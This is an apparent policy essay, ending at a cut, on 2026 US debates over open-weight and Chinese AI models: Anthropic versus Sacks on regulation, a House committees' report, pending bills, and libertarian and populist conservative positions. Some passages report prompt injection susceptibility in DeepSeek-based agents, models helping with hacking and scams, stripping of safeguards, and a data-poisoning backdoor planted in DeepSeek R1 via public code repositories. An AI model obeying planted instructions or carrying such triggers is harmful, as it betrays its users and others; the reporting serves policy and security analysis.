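David Sacks says Anthropic stirs up fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, and that would remove start-ups and open-source models as competitors. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks predicts long queues of models waiting for approval. DMVs are the state offices that issue driving licences. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* also suggests that Anthropic has a commercial motive, and argues that mandatory tests and a crackdown on distillation could significantly restrict open models.

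Amodei replied in his August post that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He cited California's SB 53, a disclosure law Anthropic supported, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He also said the company had asked the government to test frontier models more strictly than those behind them, and to slow only the best models while others, including open ones, caught up. In his view, AI concentrates power under any rules because training and running the strongest models takes so many chips, and open weights help only in part because their users need chips too.

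These exemptions address the complaint about compliance costs for small firms, although Khan warns that a start-up would still meet a "tollbooth" when it reached the frontier. They do not address the complaint about competition, because a capability threshold would first cover the strongest open models, such as K3, which are the ones that threaten Anthropic's prices. The evidence on motive is mixed. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models even though it would have helped his company directly, but action against distillation would protect the company's revenue.

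Khan describes a more specific way companies could capture a regulator. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its tests of AI self-improvement with the companies whose models it will test, and a regulator that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the technology best. She recommends that regulators consult the public and state a reason for each change in the rules.

Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates the harm regulation does. He writes that food safety rules probably favour large chains, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison works better for closed models, because a restaurant that fails an inspection can clean its kitchen and reopen, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix the copies that other people already have.

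### Testing that does not bind China

Sacks also argues that testing would handicap the United States because China will not accept the same constraints. The objection is especially strong for open models, since the best ones in 2026 were Chinese and attackers could use those instead of American ones. Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, but those rules are not evidence that it would test whether models can help with weapons.

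In July, Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China would also suffer from an AI-assisted biological attack. By November the two governments had a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step in that direction that Amodei welcomed. But reporting incidents is much easier to agree on than letting outsiders delay a release, and Amodei wants China to cooperate on testing while the United States cuts off China's supply of chips and acts against distillation.

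Altman has suggested a different incentive: access to frontier models and markets. Under his plan, described in Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), an American-led international forum would certify countries and companies and use that access to make them comply. Strong open models weaken the incentive, because a country that can download something nearly as good has less to lose by staying out. Without an agreement, American officials can warn defenders about what a Chinese open model can do once its weights are public, but they cannot stop its release.

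## The case for keeping Chinese models out and building American ones

American officials cannot stop Chinese laboratories from publishing models, but they can decide which models federal agencies use. China hawks in both parties want them to keep Chinese models out of those agencies and help American companies build better ones. The fullest statement of the case is a joint report published on 20 November 2026 by two Republican House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China.

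The report, on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, has five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. They choose these models for cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes at the price and performance they want.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the training data.
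4. China distributes open weights deliberately, with state support, to make other countries dependent, and has begun to charge for that dependence.
5. The risks grow as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

### The Huawei comparison

Garbarino and Moolenaar cite two precedents. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. Drones from the Chinese maker DJI then spread through police departments, farms and power companies before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

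The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to deal with than Huawei's equipment. An inspector can find a radio on a mast, but anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that does not disclose the model's origin. This is a good reason to think models are harder to trace, but a weaker one for thinking they are harder to remove. A company that rents its model through a cloud service can often switch to another in an afternoon. Switching takes longer if the company has fine-tuned the model or designed its software around it. The chairmen estimate that this work takes months, whereas removing Huawei's equipment took years.

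Hawks also see the low prices as a strategy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which open release and low prices bring in users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. The chairmen add that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help Chinese developers bear heavy losses. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who wanted to combine cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". As evidence that the terms are now tightening, they cite licences, such as Moonshot's, that make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. Such restrictions could cut Americans off from future models, though they would still have the ones they had already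 downloaded.

Another argument concerns influence. A company that adopts a model also takes on the choices its developers made in training, and the chairmen write that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the select committee in June 2025 that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", according to AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025). Federal tests support part of this argument. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, counts five reports in which CAISI, the government's testing unit, found Chinese open-weight models insecure and closely aligned with the Communist Party's positions. Political slant matters much more in a tool that answers questions about Taiwan than in one that sorts support tickets.

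The fear that data will flow to China applies more to Chinese apps and hosted services than to open-weight models. When the investigation began, Moolenaar warned that Chinese AI companies could pass data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere to the Chinese government, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. But a company that runs downloaded weights on American machines sends the developer no data, and Airbnb said that its few Chinese models ran only through approved American providers, as Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reported. War on the Rocks notes that many people use Chinese apps and hosted services, which send their data through servers in China.

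The chairmen say federal investigators found Chinese developers distilling American models, using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest their outputs. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) separates three complaints about distillation: that foreign competitors benefit from American research without paying for it, that foreign armed forces and intelligence services may use the results, and that the copies may keep a model's abilities while losing its safeguards. Only the last has much to do with whether the copier publishes its weights.

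### Why the hawks object to origin rather than openness

The committees' investigation covered Chinese systems that customers reach as a service as well as models that people can download, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). In a July letter to DoorDash, which the same committee released, the chairmen acknowledged that companies choose Chinese models for good practical reasons, including "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers". They asked for safeguards in sensitive uses and for stronger American open-weight models.

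This puts them at odds with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who would test any sufficiently capable model regardless of where it came from and would let American companies keep using Chinese ones. Under the committees' approach, a federal contractor could not use a small, harmless Chinese translation model, while a far more powerful American open model might qualify for public support.

Some libertarians can accept part of this case. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* acknowledges that there may be valid concerns about Chinese models in certain infrastructure, but warns against letting those concerns turn into hostility to open models in general or hold back American ones.

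### What the committees recommend

The 12 recommendations fall into five groups: build the American alternative; know which models are in use; share threat information and strengthen defences; penalise illicit extraction; and set durable rules and work with allies.

The strictest recommendations concern the government and its suppliers. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and work on federal contracts, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop agencies' cybersecurity grants from paying for them. They do not propose to ban ordinary companies from using the models. Kyle Chan of Brookings and Daniel Remler of CNAS told CNBC that procurement rules were more workable than a general ban, which might also conflict with constitutional protection for speech.

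The committees want an "AI bill of materials", along with a standard for where models come from and systematic evaluation of Chinese ones, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components. A hospital buying a scheduling assistant could learn from it that the assistant runs on a renamed copy of Alibaba's Qwen. Without such lists, a ban on Chinese models in contract work would be almost impossible to enforce. But the lists depend on honest and well-informed suppliers, and a supplier that bought a model under a new name may unknowingly misreport its origin.

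### Bills and bans

Congress has been considering similar measures since DeepSeek's rise in early 2025. The No Adversarial AI Act would have the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an inter-agency body that reviews risks in the government's technology supply, keep a public list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Agencies could not use listed AI without special approval, which would have to come from Congress and the White House budget office, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*.

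The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) aims to protect "closed-source, American-owned" models from distillation, so its main beneficiaries would be companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the government would identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, then consider adding them to the Entity List or imposing sanctions under emergency economic powers. The Center for Data Innovation thinks existing laws on hacking and trade secrets are probably too weak to stop state-affiliated copying, but wants the bill changed to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

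| Measure | Sponsors or issuer | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| No Adversarial AI Act | Republicans Moolenaar, LaHood and Sen. Scott; Democrats Krishnamoorthi, Torres and Sen. Peters | Introduced June 2025; not yet law in November 2026, when the chairmen called for a similar ban |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Republicans Huizenga and Moolenaar | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April 2026; Huizenga also offered it as an amendment to a larger bill |
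| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Republican Evans | Introduced 27 August 2026; a subcommittee approved it on 1 September |
| Annual defence bill, December 2025 | Congress | Ordered DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems within 30 days |
| Exclusion and removal order on DeepSeek | Department of Homeland Security | In effect for civilian agencies since July 2026 |
| Limits on DeepSeek on government devices | Commerce Department, Navy, New York, Tennessee, Virginia | Adopted before the Homeland Security order |

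IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports the committee vote on the theft bill, and Lawfare reports the defence bill's deadline. Lawfare also reports that seven senators cited the Huawei removal programme when they urged Commerce to scrutinise Chinese models. The bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

The Homeland Security order goes furthest of the measures now in effect. Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July, the day of the industry letter, but the department did not make it public until 19 October. Civilian agencies must stop buying and remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' tools that use its models, unless they obtain an exception. Private companies may still use DeepSeek.

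The order is broader than the reasons given for it. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) lists DeepSeek's storage of data in China, its collection of users' personal details at sign-up, and critical vulnerabilities in its iPhone app. None of these applies to a copy of the weights on an American server. The department also said that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited concerned the app, according to International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). The chairmen now want to extend the exclusion to all Chinese models.

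### Building American open models

The committees' other main proposal is a national initiative for American open-weight AI, with four parts:

- public computing power for qualified developers;
- shared facilities for evaluating models;
- lawful access to American frontier models for training;
- federal purchases that give developers a dependable customer.

Uren thinks this is the best idea in the report, because attempts to hold back Chinese laboratories have not worked as well as officials hoped. He says the report also suggests a contest like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

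Many people who oppose restrictions on publishing, including the signatories of the July industry letter, also want more American open models. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backs calls for them. The conservative Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour that would protect developers of American open weights from certain liabilities. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) argues on safety grounds that the government should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise the world will build on Chinese ones.

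The longest-running campaign for open American models is The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), which the researcher Nathan Lambert started in 2025. It argues that openness produces leadership in AI research. Google invented the transformer, the design behind leading language models, and shared it, and researchers everywhere improved on it. Chinese companies now share their work in the same way, while many of the best scientists in the United States have joined organisations that publish little. The project's 2025 blueprint called for an American laboratory for open models, with more than 10,000 advanced chips.

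The chips also need to be in one place, as Lambert argued about the Trump administration's 2025 plan in Interconnects' *The White House's Plan for Open Models*. If the government spreads a large pool of computing power across every university, no single team has enough to train a competitive model. A public programme that tried to be fair to all applicants would therefore probably fail.

American companies also publish open weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss has versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models along with much of their training data. The start-up Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open frontier models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model in early December 2026, about six months behind the best closed models available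 to the public. He put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, about three months behind them. By this measure Ergo trails Kimi by about three months, so the aim of replacing the Chinese model is ambitious but not hopeless.

Money is the bigger obstacle. If a company spends $300 million training a model and publishes the weights under a free licence, a cloud firm can download them that day and sell access for slightly more than the cost of running the chips. The developer has to charge more to recover its $300 million, so customers go to the cloud firm. Most large American open models therefore come from companies that earn their money some other way. Nvidia sells chips, Amazon rents out servers, and OpenAI sells closed models that are much better than gpt-oss. Such companies can stop publishing weights whenever it no longer suits them, as Meta did for a time in 2026. Reflection has no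 such business, and planned to earn revenue from large companies and governments that build on its models.

Government support could close the gap between cost and revenue. But if agencies buy access to an American open model from the cheapest host, its developer may get nothing, so the government would have to pay developers directly, for example to adapt their models to federal work.

Lawful access to frontier models would cut costs by letting American developers distill the best closed ones. This is consistent with the chairmen's position in April, when they accepted that distillation can be legitimate and objected to fraudulent accounts, evasion of access controls and breaches of companies' terms. But Anthropic and OpenAI would be helping to train free competitors, and Uren expects their lobbyists to be furious. Chinese laboratories could also download whatever the programme produced.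 Critics of Meta's Llama made the same complaint in 2024, and the committees accept this risk in their plan in order to have an American alternative.

### Objections and the committees' answers

Uren calls the report's treatment of security risks "a bit handwavy". The chairmen warn that ordinary tests might miss problems in Chinese models, but they might miss problems in any model. Uren thinks companies should take precautions wherever a model comes from. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models receive, produce or propose to do as untrusted.

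The committees answer that the difficulty of testing models is a reason to care who made them. A buyer who cannot rule out sabotage by inspecting a model has to judge it partly by the maker's motives and by which government can give the maker orders. This is a reasonable basis for keeping Chinese models out of power station controls, where one failure could be disastrous. The argument does not show that any Chinese model has been sabotaged, and it gives little reason to worry about a chatbot that helps people rebook a holiday.

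The evidence is better for weaknesses that nobody has hidden. According to a June report from CNAS, agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those running on American models to follow malicious instructions, such as commands an attacker has planted in an email. That would directly harm the company using the agent. CNAS also cites a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Such help would mostly harm people other than the company running the model. Buyers can test for both faults, and CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.

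Cost is the objection companies raise most. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through paid services, although the committees did not calculate what companies spend running open models themselves. Remler told CNBC that the administration might worry about harming start-ups that rely on Chinese models. War on the Rocks warns that each new compliance burden may push developers towards less regulated alternatives, including services hosted in China, where their data is at greater risk.

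The chairmen reply that they want "appropriately tailored safeguards" for sensitive uses and an American alternative for everyone else. But the ban on Chinese models in federal contract work could affect many companies, since those with even some government business might have to keep separate tools for it. The committees' second finding is that no American open-weight model yet meets the market's demands on price and performance, so a ban that came before the national initiative had produced one would raise contractors' costs. Some firms may move away from Chinese models without a ban. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing them out because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

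Amodei objects that a ban on American companies would not bind the people most likely to do harm. Two of the chairmen's own examples support this. Several South Korean banks and other financial institutions were breached in late September and early October, and public reports said the attacker had used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, a Chinese company already on the Entity List, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The chairmen write that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The dates they give put the lag at about five months, which is within the four to seven months that Britain's AI Security Institute had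 estimated in July.

Rules about which models American agencies and contractors may run would not have protected the Korean banks. The committees intend the bans to protect the systems that would otherwise run Chinese models, and they deal with attackers through separate recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defences. That is a coherent answer to Amodei, but it exposes a problem with their plan to build American open models. If the national initiative succeeds, anyone will be able to download its models and remove their safeguards as easily as they can with Z.ai's, and the committees' objection to Chinese origin doesn't help decide when an American model would be too dangerous to publish.

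## How libertarian and populist conservatives have moved

Garbarino and Moolenaar object to models because they are Chinese. Libertarian and populist conservatives have instead argued since 2023 about whether government should restrain AI companies at all, and their views on open weights mostly follow from that argument. Libertarians have kept nearly the same position on weights since then, though by July 2026 it had led them to defend Chinese models as well as American ones. Distrust of large technology firms has led some populists to demand government approval of powerful models and others to favour open weights.

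### Libertarian conservatives in opposition

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the libertarian case early, in an essay on 6 June 2023. He compared the campaign for AI safety rules to Prohibition, when sincere reformers lent legitimacy to a ban that enriched bootleggers. He expected the largest AI companies to profit from safety rules in the same way, and wanted open-source AI to spread freely and compete with those companies.

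On the same day, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the leaked LLaMA weights. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, called their letter a "nasty gram" and a threat to open source in R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. He thought open source was an easy target because officials find it hard to control and sellers of proprietary software would like to see a competitor disappear. The letter did not deter Meta. Within weeks, VentureBeat covered reports that the company planned to make LLaMA available for commercial use, and Meta released Llama 2 on those terms that July.

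In November 2023 Andreessen Horowitz and a group of founders and researchers wrote to President Biden that his executive order defined dual-use foundation models broadly enough to catch open-source developers. In 2024 the firm campaigned against SB 1047, the California safety bill, arguing in part that no developer could be responsible for what strangers did with published weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The firm had invested in both open-weight and closed developers, including Mistral, which publishes weights, and OpenAI, which at the time did not publish the weights of its main models. But most start-ups build on someone else's model, so an investor in start-ups gains when there are many to choose from.

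The Republican Party adopted part of this case in its July 2024 platform, promising to repeal Biden's order, which it blamed for hindering innovation, and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform had nothing specific on model weights. Biden had left developers free to publish them, so opposing his order did not amount to defending publication.

### Sacks and Krishnan in office

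After the election, Trump made David Sacks, a venture investor, his AI and crypto czar and Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner, his senior policy adviser on AI. Krishnan was an architect of the AI Action Plan and helped write the December 2025 order against state AI laws, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. Their light-touch approach often put them at odds with Trump's populist supporters, who feared that AI would displace workers.

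That conflict was mostly about AI regulation in general. In July 2025, after populists including Steve Bannon campaigned against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The December order pursued much of the same aim without Congress.

On open weights, the libertarians influenced policy mainly by preventing government action. Krishnan was a key voice among the officials who, according to Axios, stopped four measures against Chinese models in 2025. But his public explanation of American policy was more nationalist than libertarian. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he described the race as a contest to get most of the world using American chips, models and applications, and said "the metric is market share". He suggested it could be measured by counting the tokens that each country's models process.

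By that measure, an American start-up that switches from Claude to Kimi reduces the US share in models, even if it runs Kimi on Nvidia chips and sells an American application. Someone can consistently want Chinese models to stay legal and to lose to American ones, but the two aims are easy to reconcile only while American models are winning customers.

Neither man rejected all government testing. In May 2026 Krishnan was on the team that helped persuade Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*. Sacks objected when he thought a voluntary arrangement might become compulsory. The Spokesman-Review reported that he persuaded Trump to delay that spring's executive order because companies might end up needing the government's permission to release a model. Anthropic's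 June recall lent some support to his concern, as did executives' statements in August that skipping the voluntary review would be risky.

### Defending Chinese models from outside

Sacks announced in March 2026 that his time as czar was over, although he went on to co-chair the president's science council. Krishnan left at the end of June to start an outside institution for technology policy. Their departures weakened the libertarians inside the government. Axios reported that national security hawks had grown louder. It cited a source close to the administration who said that leading AI laboratories or their allies brought an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months.

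Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July. The next day Sacks called it "concerning" and an example of how to lose the AI race, and he blamed American rules, according to *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"* (Constantin, 2026). On 19 July he wrote that the leading closed laboratories, "already a duopoly" in revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Within days he told people to stop panicking about Kimi because Trump's approach was working. He drew the same policy conclusion when he was alarmed and when he was reassuring others, so K3 did little to test his view.

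His bluntest exchange that week was with Dean Ball, another former member of Trump's AI team, who had been a senior White House adviser before becoming a strategist at OpenAI. News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) describes posts in which Ball called open-weight models "decelerationist" because they discourage investment in AI infrastructure, and warned of "AI communism". He suggested that the administration's best move would be to create regulatory risk around Chinese models without banning them. The Federal Reserve, for example, could issue a bulletin mentioning possible backdoors. Banks could then still use Kimi without breaking a rule, but few compliance departments would approve it.

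Sacks called this "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" and "completely unacceptable". Ball later said he had been making a prediction, not a recommendation, and that he supports open source until AI becomes too dangerous. Even so, the exchange showed that veterans of the same White House could disagree about Chinese models. Their new roles probably contributed, since OpenAI sells access to closed models. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* notes that Microsoft's chief executive said in 2000 that Linux had "the characteristics of communism". In 2026 Microsoft hosted the industry letter in defence of open weights.

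Sacks argued on the All-In podcast, summarised in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), that once a Chinese company has published a model's weights, Americans can run and retrain them on their own computers without sending anything back to China, and the result is "not a Chinese model anymore". He said that calling such models tainted would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. The Atlantic Council also pointed out that anyone drafting a ban would have to decide how to treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

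Retraining can change a model a great deal, but a company that fine-tunes Kimi for programming keeps most of what Moonshot put into it, including any weakness that nobody has looked for. Customers can learn little from that company's nationality about whether anyone has checked the model for such weaknesses.

The libertarian position on publishing model weights had hardly moved since 2023. Andreessen warned that year that large AI companies would use safety rules to suppress open competitors, and Sacks made the same charge in 2026. Andreessen Horowitz was also consistent, and signed the July industry letter. But by 2026 the threat of restriction came from officials in a Republican administration rather than from Democrats. The best open models were also Chinese by then, so defending open weights to help start-ups that could not afford closed models meant defending Chinese models too.

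### Distillation and the America First Policy Institute

Sacks shifted his emphasis on distillation. In January 2025, days into his job as czar, he said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and that this might be intellectual property theft. By July 2026 he was saying on the podcast that stealing a company's weights would be software theft, but that training on a model's outputs was a different matter. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had defended learning from other people's published work, so they could hardly object when others learned from theirs. His remedy changed less. In 2025 he expected the leading companies to protect themselves against distillation, and in 2026 he told them to strengthen their safeguards and enforce their terms of service.

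One of his examples blurs his own distinction. He said that Cursor and the start-up Thinking Machines had both used Kimi K2.5 as a foundation for further training. Cursor started from Kimi's weights, but Thinking Machines, according to Gordon, learned from the model's outputs. Since Moonshot had published the model, nobody accused Thinking Machines of stealing. The example supports Sacks's claim that learning from another model is ordinary practice, but it does not settle whether a company may do so against the owner's wishes.

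The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded in 2021 by former officials of Trump's first administration, takes the opposite view. Its director of AI policy, Yusuf Mahmood, told the House select committee on China on 16 April 2026 that Chinese companies were conducting a state-backed campaign to steal American AI. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood 2026) emphasises deception. It cites Anthropic's finding that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had generated more than 16 million exchanges with the company's models, over 13 million of them by the Chinese developer MiniMax. This is the best answer to Sacks's comparison with reading the web, because opening thousands of accounts under false names, in breach of a contract, goes beyond learning from what a company has chosen to publish.

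Mahmood's estimate of what the campaign achieved is weaker. Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and he argued that distillation would naturally produce so steady a gap, while independent innovation would be unlikely to. But Chinese laboratories could also stay a fairly constant distance behind by adopting methods that American researchers have published, or by working on the same problems a little later with fewer chips. Mahmood acknowledged that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

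He proposed four measures to the committee:

- The National Security Agency would coordinate a task force on distillation with other agencies and industry.
- Congress would protect employees who report security weaknesses at AI companies.
- The Pentagon would set minimum security standards for large AI developers.
- Government experts would stage mock attacks on laboratories that volunteered, to find their weak points.

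None of these would stop an American developer from publishing weights, or an American company from running Chinese ones. Mahmood was mostly thinking about closed models, and he called the theft of weights one of the most acute dangers because a thief could use them immediately. The security standards would matter less to a developer that planned to publish its weights, because anyone could then download them. The standards could still protect the developer's unpublished methods and keep intruders from tampering with training.

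Mahmood also described how a Western researcher working alone planted manipulated text in public code repositories in 2025, guessing that AI companies would collect it. DeepSeek did, and its R1 model came out with a hidden trigger that the researcher could use to get past its safeguards. Mahmood worried that Chinese intelligence could do the same to American models. But the episode also complicates the hawks' case against Chinese models, because a buyer who finds a backdoor in one cannot assume that the Chinese developer put it there, or that American models are free of backdoors.

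The institute's position is between those of the two strands. Mahmood praised private competition and contrasted it with the nationalisation he thought China might attempt. He also wanted Congress to give CAISI, the federal testing unit, $50 million to $100 million a year, compared with the roughly $30 million it had received in total since 2023. The libertarians had warned for three years that large AI companies could turn government powers against their competitors, but Mahmood worried more that the government did not understand the technology well enough to defend it.

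### Hawley's record

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has the most detailed record on open-weight models of any populist. It begins with the LLaMA letter, which he and Blumenthal signed as the senior members of a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law. The model's full weights had appeared on BitTorrent within days of its release to researchers in February 2023.

In the copy published by Josh Hawley's Senate office (2023), the senators wrote that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in an open model, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could harm competition and further entrench the largest technology firms. But they argued that, for the time being, misuse outweighed these benefits. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and begs for money, while LLaMA wrote it. They added that a company running a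 closed model could respond to such abuse, but criminals would always have access to LLaMA.

Begging notes are a small harm compared with the biological and cyber attacks that dominated the debate by 2026, and a fraudster can write one without help. The senators' questions have stayed more relevant than their examples. They asked Meta what risk assessment it had done before release, why it had not let researchers use the model through a service it controlled, and whether it had a policy for withholding models above a certain level of ability or size. Two years later, Meta said publicly that it would have to be careful about which models it released.

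The day after the letter, Hawley announced five principles for AI legislation (Josh Hawley's Senate office, *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*, 2023). He wanted privacy protections, age limits, a right for individuals to sue, and licences for developers of generative AI. He also wanted to block imports of AI technology from China and stop American companies from helping China to develop it. His two main bills of 2025 grew out of the licensing and China principles.

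Josh Hawley introduced the first bill, to decouple American AI development from China, on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. He said in his Senate office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) that "every dollar and gig of data that flows into Chinese AI" would be used against the United States. That worry applies to DeepSeek's app but not to copies of R1 that people run themselves.

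The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would have prohibited the import of any AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. The bill defines technology to include software but does not define importation, so a court might have had to decide whether downloading a file counts. TechInformed (2025) treated downloading as importing and reported that anyone who downloaded R1 could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill borrows its penalties for wilful imports from export-control law. The much-quoted fine of up to $100 million for companies is the penalty for violating a separate ban on research with Chinese institutions and firms.

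The same bill might also have affected American open models. It would have banned exports of AI technology to China, and the section containing the ban makes no exception for published material. An American company that posted weights on a website open to Chinese users could therefore have been at risk of violating the ban. Two weeks earlier, Biden's officials had expressly exempted published weights from their own export controls. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, called the bill sweeping and warned that it could damage American technical dominance.

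Hawley's second bill, introduced with Blumenthal on 29 September 2025, treats American and Chinese models alike. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for any system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill defines deployment to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system".

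Anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for commercial use would also count as a developer if the system was above the threshold, so a start-up that retrained a very large open model might have to join the programme. Hawley's first bill would have barred American companies from importing Chinese models. The second would let companies use them, but might require them to submit their altered versions for testing if the originals were large enough.

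The second bill would require developers to take part in testing, after which the department would give them a formal report on the risks. A developer that had cooperated could still publish the weights, however alarming the report. Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including options for licensing, which Hawley had demanded in 2023. Neither bill has become law.

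Hawley's position changed little between 2023 and 2025. DeepSeek gave him an occasion to act on his views about China, and his demand for licensing looked less eccentric as AI systems grew more powerful. But neither of his 2025 bills has any provision to preserve the benefits that his 2023 letter had credited to open models, such as their value as a check on the largest firms.

### The populists who want approval

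In January 2026 Bannon, a former White House strategist who hosts the *War Room* podcast, called the heads of the leading AI firms the "four horsemen of the apocalypse" and said AI "must be stopped, slowed down". Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* describes the dispute in Trump's movement as one between secular techno-libertarians and religious traditionalists.

In May, Bannon and more than 50 other conservatives signed a letter to Trump from the group Humans First. They asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment, including those that could help with biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or the manipulation of financial markets. Bannon said the letter "takes us next level", because even officials who wanted testing had not backed mandatory approval, according to Straight Arrow News' *Conservative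 group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns*. Trump's June order required neither testing nor approval.

Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader, chairs Humans First. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) reported in June that she was planning rallies against data centres in five states and had found allies among progressive advocates of AI safety. Kremer said the AI companies cared only about "power and control and money".

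Bannon and Humans First have spoken about powerful AI in general, not about open weights. Their approval rule would still affect open weights, since officials could approve a filtered service but refuse to let the developer publish the same model's weights. A rule aimed at the largest companies could therefore strengthen them. Andreessen predicted in 2023 that well-meaning reformers would help the incumbents in this way.

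Supporters of approval can reasonably answer that open weights do little for a worker who loses a job to AI, since an employer can replace people with a free model as easily as with an expensive one. If the danger is a biological weapon, the size of the company that made the model also matters little. Their position is consistent if the main danger is what AI does to ordinary people, but less so if it is a few companies controlling the technology.

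### Vance and the populists who favour open weights

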